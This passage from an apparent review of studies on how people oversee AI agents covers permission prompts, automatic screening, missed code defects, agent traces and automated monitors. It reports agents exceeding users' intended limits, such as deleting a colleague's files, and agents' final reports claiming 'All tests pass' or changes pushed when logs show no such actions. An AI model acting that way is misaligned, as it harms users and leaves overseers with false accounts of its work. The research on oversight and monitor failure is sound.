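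Another proposal is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. This fits developers' stated concerns. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents were less willing to let an agent delete files, and interviewees relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can reverse an action. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested whether this improves decisions, and software cannot always identify which actions are serious. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their consequences, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Reversibility is also the wrong test for some harms. Reading a private file changes nothing on the computer, but the loss of privacy can't be undone once the agent's operator has seen the contents.

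Grouping decisions has better experimental support, though the evidence is indirect. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints by weighing the time each check takes against the time lost if an error runs on and the agent has to redo the work. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. They finished 13.5% faster with checkpoints along the way than with only a final check, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The gain was about 29% when the error came early, but when it came late, the checkpoints took slightly more time than they saved. The study did not test whether a few checks are better than a prompt for every action.

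### Automatic screening

The evidence on automatic screening is the most extensive and the most mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on work by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

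Yang and colleagues focused on cases of this kind and got much worse results. They recorded what three coding agents did when users' requests were vague, and how each product's screening model responded. Claude Code's screening model approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. One of these was the deletion of the colleague's files. Stronger models did not reliably do better. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read.

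Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as that the agent could delete only the user's own files. The screening models then approved fewer bad actions (8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex) and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 runs. One sentence stating the limits at the start may therefore protect the user better than many later prompts, provided the user thinks of those limits in time.

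This explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, and a model has an advantage in spotting such commands because it does not get fatigued. The limits in Yang and colleagues' test existed only in the user's mind or in the benchmark's answer key. A person who read the request to delete a colleague's files might have recognised the name, whereas a screening model had no information showing that the name mattered.

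### What else a request can reveal

Fewer requests also give users fewer chances to notice problems, including ones unrelated to security. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% mentioned a risky command. A screening model that checks for danger won't stop an agent that is doing the wrong task safely. Auto mode makes this somewhat more likely to happen, because it also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found individual requests easy to understand but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing permissions. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that agents push people out of the loop, and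 users contribute to this when they choose to receive fewer requests.

Even when users keep permission requests, refusing one may not have the effect they want. Another interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

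The loss from removing permission prompts depends on how often they would have made users notice something. Anthropic's figure of about 5% suggests the loss is small for dangerous commands late in a long session. Nobody has measured how often a routine prompt alerts users to a misunderstood task. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people are more willing to object when they can see what the agent intends to do, and a plan requires one decision instead of dozens. But users approve a plan before the agent has met any obstacles, so they may never see the changes it makes in response.

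## Missed mistakes in work that looks finished

When an agent returns finished work, the user has to decide whether to accept it. A failed test or an error message makes that decision easy. A *silent defect* is an error that causes no failed test or warning, so the user finds it only by looking for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find such defects in an agent's code and traced what people did when they missed one.

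### Lapses that people notice later

The researchers first interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. They asked them to recall times they had accepted AI output without checking it carefully. People had often done this on purpose, because they were in a hurry, little depended on the result, or the AI had done well so far. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

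Staying busy did not prevent these lapses. People kept prompting, approving actions and requesting repairs while caring only about whether the result worked. One person said a long session could still be mindless if their replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". After asking an agent to build something, another would check a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

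Some interviewees knew at the time they were checking too little, and one called it "more of a discipline problem". Others realised only afterwards. One said of being really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

Interviews can only uncover failures that people eventually noticed and still remember. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure in how the agent had carried out its task, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types of failure that the researchers had collected from online forums. When participants read short scenarios instead, every type was familiar to at least one of them from experience.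 They also tended to rate the most serious types, such as an agent bypassing a security control, as the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how often people miss such failures.

### Six small programs with planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors themselves so that they could count the ones people missed. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. For each task, participants read a list of requirements and asked a coding agent to write one function, which it put straight into the file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they could hand in the work, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

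Each person received correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code had a silent defect but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had an obvious defect, such as returning an empty result, so the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions across participants. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, then did three more tasks with the conditions in the same order.

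One task, called Billing, was to calculate what each club member owed. The program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. If a member paid 40 dollars and got 40 dollars back, it would report a total of 40 instead of zero. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose the error. The participant had to test a refund or read the code that handled refunds, notice the error and correct it.

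Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is a person's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what a person visibly does to find or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running a test.
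- *Effective oversight* means that the person found and fixed the planted defect. The researchers scored this as yes or no.

A company can log whether employees open and test an agent's work, which measures behaviour, or survey them, which measures perception, but neither method measures how many errors they miss.

### Confident misses

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, compared with 4.22 and 3.94 in the second round.

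| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
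| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Confidence was highest for Billing, where people did best, but it was not much lower for Conflicts, where 11 of 12 people missed the defect. Finding and correcting an error is a good reason to feel confident, but someone who never came across the error can feel just as confident because, as far as they know, nothing has gone wrong.

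People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. They gave these ratings afterwards, so finding an error may itself have made them feel thorough.

The closest parallel is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a program's result is right. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as good as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanatory comments did not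 improve their accuracy overall, and comments that left out part of what the assertion required made them more confident than no comment did.

The problem also affects experts in other fields. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Nobody in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment checked code written by a human colleague, so it cannot show whether people are worse at finding an agent's mistakes than at finding another person's.

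### Where the checking stopped

Most participants who missed a defect had checked the code in some way. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used people's messages to the agent, their test code and the software's logs to trace how far each person got. The 43 misses break down as follows.

| How far the person got | Missed defects |
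|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the misses, the person never tested anything specific to the task. When people did produce evidence of the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. The hardest part was therefore thinking of what might be wrong. One participant doing the Tags task noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried mixing them and found the error.

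Other participants left this thinking to the agent. One copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that a program may get wrong). Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but the user needs to know what the tests cover. If the agent has misunderstood how refunds work, its tests may well contain the same mistake.

People often look for a specific error only once they suspect one, so they may miss a silent defect if nothing looks off. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions. The programmers decided that an assertion was wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of those they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected it was wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a similar pattern from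 Gu and colleagues' study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated data analyses. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done, then considered whether the results made sense once something looked off.

The breakdown of the misses depends partly on judgement. One researcher classified all the data, and a second independently classified about a quarter of it and agreed 75% of the time. The classification also relies on visible actions, so someone who read the code carefully without typing anything could look careless. Two people fixed a defect without any targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code.

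### Improvement in the second round

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. About the same share did extra checks in each round (about 92% and 91%), but their checks were more successful in the second, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

Between the rounds, participants learned how their first three programs had performed. One person, who had felt sure of all three but failed one, thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. This suggests that people can find many more defects when they have a reason to look. Practice may also explain some of the gain, since everyone had already done three similar tasks. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

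Users rarely get this kind of feedback in ordinary work. A manager who receives a spreadsheet with a hidden error may discover it months later or never, and in the meantime the spreadsheet looks like another success for the agent.

### After a visible failure

The interviewee who found the invented article had become more careful after an obvious mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues looked for the same effect in the experiment. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful, and that a single success may undo this.

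The difference was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. But only six people had a correct task in between, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Another comparison in the same experiment casts more doubt on the idea that a visible failure helped briefly and the benefit then wore off. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the benefit had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Something else may have held those six people back, or the drop may have been chance. The improvement from 39% to 50% is also small for groups of this size. The 39% is itself an imperfect baseline, because half of those tasks were in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

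In other experiments, people were less willing to rely on an AI after seeing it make errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

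This reluctance can last. In an older experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people who had seen an AI give confidently wrong answers bet less on it, and their bets were still lower after the fortieth question. Neither experiment measured whether people found more errors, and a person can trust an agent less without knowing what to test.

### Programming skill and experience with agents

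In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants rated their own skill, and the beginner and advanced groups were small. With two silent defects each, the six beginners fixed two of 12 and the seven advanced programmers fixed eight of 14. The trend still makes sense, because experienced programmers have seen many programs fail when two times are exactly equal or a list is out of order, so they know to test for such cases.

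People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at finding defects than people who rarely did. This is not very surprising, because people who use an agent learn to spot its mistakes only if they find out about them.

In the larger experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, neither general programming experience nor Python expertise predicted how accurately people judged assertions, which is a reason for caution about assuming that programming skill helps. The tasks were different, and experience may help more when people have to decide what to test than when they judge a single line of logic. No study has tested this explanation.

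Experienced programmers may also read code more carefully. In a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found a modest correlation of 0.27 between years of experience and careful reading of AI-generated code. A quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Careful readers reported fewer such bugs, although they may remember them differently.

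An agent can write code that its user cannot evaluate. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so they ran the tests and accepted it. One of the earlier interviewees felt their coding skills were getting rusty from generating everything with AI, and that loss of skill would make such code harder to judge.

### Pauses, eye movements and heart rate

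If software could detect when users had stopped checking properly, it could remind them to look again. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze, heart activity and breathing, and compared the tasks where people fixed a silent defect with those where they missed it.

The clearest difference was time, with tasks taking 10.8 minutes on average when people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the gap arises because people who find an error then have to correct it and test the program again. But detection also seems to take time. Participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues did not have to fix anything, and they still spent 123 seconds on average when they spotted an incorrect assertion, compared with 97 seconds when they accepted one. Extra time is not always enough, however. People spent longer on Conflicts than on Billing,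 and almost all of them missed the defect in Conflicts.

Participants also paused more on tasks where they fixed the defect, spending 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. The extra pauses probably reflect careful checking, which involves reading the code, returning to the requirements and thinking through unusual cases, none of which needs a keyboard. A person who keeps sending the agent short requests produces more activity but may never stop to think about refunds. The researchers could not confirm this explanation because the logs don't distinguish thinking from waiting for the agent to reply.

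*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among students using a tool that suggests code as they type. Students who spent longer on the suggestions did better on questions that tested their attention, while those who more often accepted suggestions with the tab key did worse.

Eye movements were much less useful. Across all participants, people made 147 *fixations* (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per minute on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 167 on tasks where they didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded, so the overall difference probably came from differences between people. After the researchers accounted for how long each task took, fixations did not reliably indicate success.

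Averages over a whole task may also hide the few seconds in which a person notices a defect on a single line. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues that linked the time people spent looking at the faulty lines to the number of bugs they found. A system that monitors users cannot use this measure unless the faulty lines have already been identified.

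Looking longer also does not necessarily mean checking better. In Khojah and colleagues' own experiment, 32 software practitioners reviewed code written by humans, some of which was labelled as AI-written. When the code was complex, they looked at the code with this label for up to 60% longer, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change.

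In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not differ reliably between missed and fixed defects, or between correct and faulty code. They mostly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on. The pulse sensor in the smart glasses was too noisy to use. An earlier prototype by Hijazi and colleagues, described in *GazePrinter* (2026), was meant to predict the quality of a code review from gaze and variations in heart rate. Dissanayake and colleagues' newer results suggest that whole-task averages from consumer devices are too crude to predict this.

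### From short tasks to real reviews

The 39% detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, so a different selection of defects could have given a very different average. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of the share of silent defects people find at work.

Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the rate. The agent's first version was wrong in four out of six tasks, and participants saw their results halfway through, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most users of a good agent. Each program was also a single function that a person could read in full, whereas an agent at work may change many files. On the other hand, participants had little to lose, and one said they would have checked more in a high-stakes task but "these tasks felt low stakes". The planted errors may also differ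 from the ones that current agents make.

Evidence from real projects covers a longer period but cannot show what people missed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

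Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But as with approvals of permission requests, the agents may have improved. Their makers updated them during the period, and reviewers have less to say about code with fewer faults. Yu and colleagues had no data on which approved changes later proved faulty.

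## What an agent's record of its work shows the user

The programmers who missed silent defects could read all the code, but someone who asks an agent for a price or a recommendation gets an answer that doesn't show where it came from. To check it, they can redo the task or look at the *trace*, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user. In Magentic-UI, the trace also includes a short summary of each group of actions, and the user can open a screenshot from the matching line of text.

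### Long records and short summaries

A trace has to be detailed, because the only sign of an error may be one line of text or one corner of a screenshot. But most of the detail has no bearing on the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 runs of web agents by hand and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the result. The runs averaged 12 steps, of which only about three were needed for verification. The others were mostly scrolling, loading home pages, failed clicks and searches that found nothing useful.

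In the user study for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing research agents' work, runs lasted 84 minutes on average and left about 170 items to look through, many of them retrieved papers. In a typical run, the agent also put off 22 options and ruled out six. Atlas shows these options as branches on a diagram, and the user can select one to read the agent's recorded reason for putting it off or ruling it out.

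Many agents also write a final report, which is quick to read but leaves out most of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions in more than 5,000 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Many of the omitted actions were probably routine, so the low figure does not show that the reports were misleading.

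Some claims, however, had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of those 99 claims, but the researchers accepted only 36%.

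Reports also tended to resemble the original plan when the agent had departed from it. The order of actions in the report matched the log more closely when the agent had kept to the plan. A user who approved a plan could therefore read a report that fits it and wrongly assume that the agent had followed it. This measurement is coarse, though, because a typical report contained only four claims.

### The aquarium passes

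Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old if they went four times a year.

The agent has to find the price of each person's day ticket, add up the prices for one visit, multiply the total by four and subtract the cost of the passes. A one-dollar error in the price of the five-year-old's ticket therefore changes the answer by four dollars.

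Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate but still did not get the right answer. Participants could not tell from the total alone that a price had been guessed, because it looked just as precise as a total based on a real price.

The agent also had to make choices that the request left open. Ticket prices varied by day, and Washington residents could get a different price. The agent assumed that the family lived outside the state, and only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

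Nine of the 12 participants found the trace too wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Reading it did not always reveal mistakes. When the agent ordered a pizza, the trace listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. Some people noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

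### Three ways to summarise a run

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, looked at finished runs and decided whether the answers were right. They always had the full trace, along with one of three summaries:

- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
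- A *specification* listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would not bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
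| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The specification looks best, but each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart may have had harder tasks. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. People also spent longest with the specification and consulted the full trace more often when using it, and this extra checking may explain some of its advantage.

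The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the specification showed a tick for it. A real product would have to generate the summaries automatically, which could introduce further mistakes.

Six participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant said that citations "force us to go on the same path" as the agent, which makes it hard to think of other sources. A list of assumptions shows the user that the agent could have taken other paths, as Sidecar's list of unrequested decisions does during a run. Another participant liked the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other two designs had conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

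### Why a sensible process persuades people

Half of the participants in the second study justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." In the aquarium task, a careful person would also look up the prices of tickets and passes, multiply by four and subtract. But those steps look the same whether the agent read the youth price or guessed it.

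A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because an agent can choose a reasonable method and still carry out a step badly. A flowchart mostly shows the method, which may be why people did worst with it. Looking at the process helped when the method had a gap. For example, one participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

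Supporting evidence can persuade users in a similar way. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display had evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". A user who forgets a criterion won't notice that the evidence for it is missing. Several people did not open every screenshot for an item, and some wrongly believed they had checked thoroughly.

Experiments with single AI answers have found similar effects. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Of the answers people accepted after seeing the full reasoning, 42% were wrong, though this share depends partly on how many wrong answers the researchers included. The share was lowest when people saw arguments for and against the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended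 more on whether they agreed with a model's conclusion than on whether its reasoning was sound. They also tended to accept reasoning with missing steps, apparently because they thought the steps were too obvious to mention.

### Faster checks and more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. A tick, question mark or cross beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, left it uncertain or found contradictory information. Users could click separate icons under each requirement and assumption to reach the relevant text, code or screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two conditions. Participants had about five minutes for each run and could search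 the web themselves.

The researchers reported the results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) / standard deviation

*J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

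When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The 41-second difference, divided by a standard deviation of about 62 and multiplied by a correction of 0.97, gives a *g* of −0.65. The minus sign means the new interface was faster.

Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, so the whole improvement came from people accepting two right answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

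When people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface (*g* = 0.85). When they accepted a right answer, their confidence was slightly lower with the new interface, at 4.71 compared with 5.05. So people felt surer about the right answers they accepted than about the wrong ones with the ordinary trace, but about equally sure of both with the new interface. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness in the coding experiment, where people who missed a defect felt almost as sure as those who fixed it.

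These estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence intervals for speed and accuracy both include zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors starts at 0.01. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have made people overconfident. They also note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have made accuracy more similar across conditions.

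Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their tool, HANSEL, reopens the web pages the agent relied on, keeps its filters and searches in place, and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people used it for four tasks and an ordinary display for another four. On tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without, a difference that chance could explain. But confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 with the tool. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

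Saving time without losing accuracy is useful in itself. But neither study tested the risk that people who feel more confident will check less in everyday use, when no researcher is watching and no one has asked them to find the right answer.

### What counts as a correct answer

The aquarium question has no single right answer until someone decides which day's price to use. Three participants noticed that prices varied. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third only weekend prices. They had not specified this in advance, probably because they did not expect prices to vary.

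Other participants changed their goal after seeing what the agent had produced. Some added food to an order once they saw the menu, and others asked for a different format. When a restaurant's website caused technical problems, one person asked for a table comparing several sellers instead. In 2024 Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this kind of change *criteria drift*. People often need to see some output before they can say what they want.

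Users can also lower their standards. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". The study doesn't show whether this was a sensible decision not to spend more time on a sixth recipe or whether the participant lowered the standard because a finished list was already there.

An agent's assumptions can depend on the layout of a web page. Magentic-UI consistently treated the family as Washington residents for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but as non-residents for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. Layout can also affect which answer a benchmark marks as correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that when several answers were reasonable, the official one followed the easiest path through the website.

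### What stronger agents would change

The second study used runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the third used runs by GPT-5. Current agents are much more capable and would probably find the youth price more often, so the 10 wrong answers out of 12 are a poor guide to how often agents fail today.

A stronger agent still has to ask where the family lives and which day they will visit, unless it already has that information. It also can't find out in advance about preferences the user forms only after seeing the result. Longer tasks also produce longer traces, so better agents may leave their users with more to review.

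Fewer errors could also make the remaining ones harder to catch, as older research on complacency suggests. These agent studies did not test this, because they did not vary how often the agent failed. Two-thirds of the answers in the second study were wrong, and half in the third, so participants had good reason to be suspicious.

### Automated monitors

If a trace is too long for the user to read, another language model could go through it and point out the choices the user should know about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for testing such monitors on software projects. It has three parts with 100 cases each.

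In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from the document describing a program. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies, such as how the program scores unanswered questions. In SilentSwap, the monitor has to find five behaviours that the researchers changed in each program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests.

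FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. A monitor reads the record up to just before the objection and has to identify which of the agent's decisions prompted it. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with an "evidence graph". A conventional program builds it by grouping related pieces of evidence, such as a request, the agent's actions and its response, and linking the groups. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the range across the eight models.

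| Test | What the score measures | Original material | With evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the deleted requirements without reporting false ones | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the altered lines of code | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision the developer objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

The graph helped least on FeedbackTrace, the test closest to what a user needs. Monitors also had more difficulty with long records. Working from the original material, three of the models cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest FeedbackTrace records, but only 42% of the longest.

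The researchers examined the same three models' failures on FeedbackTrace with the graph and found that the model had always received the relevant evidence. Having the evidence was therefore not enough for the monitors, just as it was not enough for the people who accepted wrong answers in the Magentic-UI studies.

A monitor that raises too many alarms gives the user more to check. In a separate test, the researchers gave the three models 50 FeedbackTrace cases that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the cases that contained such a decision, but also 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 raised false alarms in only 16% of cases but missed almost half of the decisions worth reporting.

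Suppose ten of every 100 sessions (an invented figure) contain a decision the user should see. At these rates, GLM-5.3 would flag about five of the ten and 14 of the other 90. Luna would flag about nine of the ten and 76 of the other 90, so its user would still have to look at about 85 of the 100 sessions.

These scores probably understate what monitors can do. All eight models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set to low, and none was among the newest from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the main tests included only cases with something to find.

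Sun and colleagues also added the graph and a set of review instructions to Codex and ran five research tasks with and without them. In one task, the agent trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) and could use an extra pool of training examples. Without the review, it reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points. With the review, it found that eight of the 80 extra examples came from the data meant for testing the classifier, told the user and rejected the apparent improvement. The researchers ran each task only once in each condition, so the results don't show how often a review would catch such problems.

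In another task, the plan did not specify whether the classifier should maximize accuracy or find as many positive cases as possible. Without the review, the agent chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but reduced the share of positive cases it found from 100% to 33%. It explained only in its final report that it had assumed accuracy was the priority. With the review, it asked the user before choosing, and the user also chose accuracy. The right choice depends on what the classifier is for and how much a missed case matters, which the user had to judge because the plan gave no priority.

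## Steering an agent before, during and after a task

In the classifier task, the review led the agent to ask its question while the user could still change the outcome. Users often have to work out for themselves when they can still do so. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's assurance at the launch of agent mode that "you're always in control" because the user can interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for deploying agents that operate a computer, lists five common controls: a preview of the plan, confirmation before certain steps, a way to pause or take over, an explanation of each action, and a preference for actions the user can undo.

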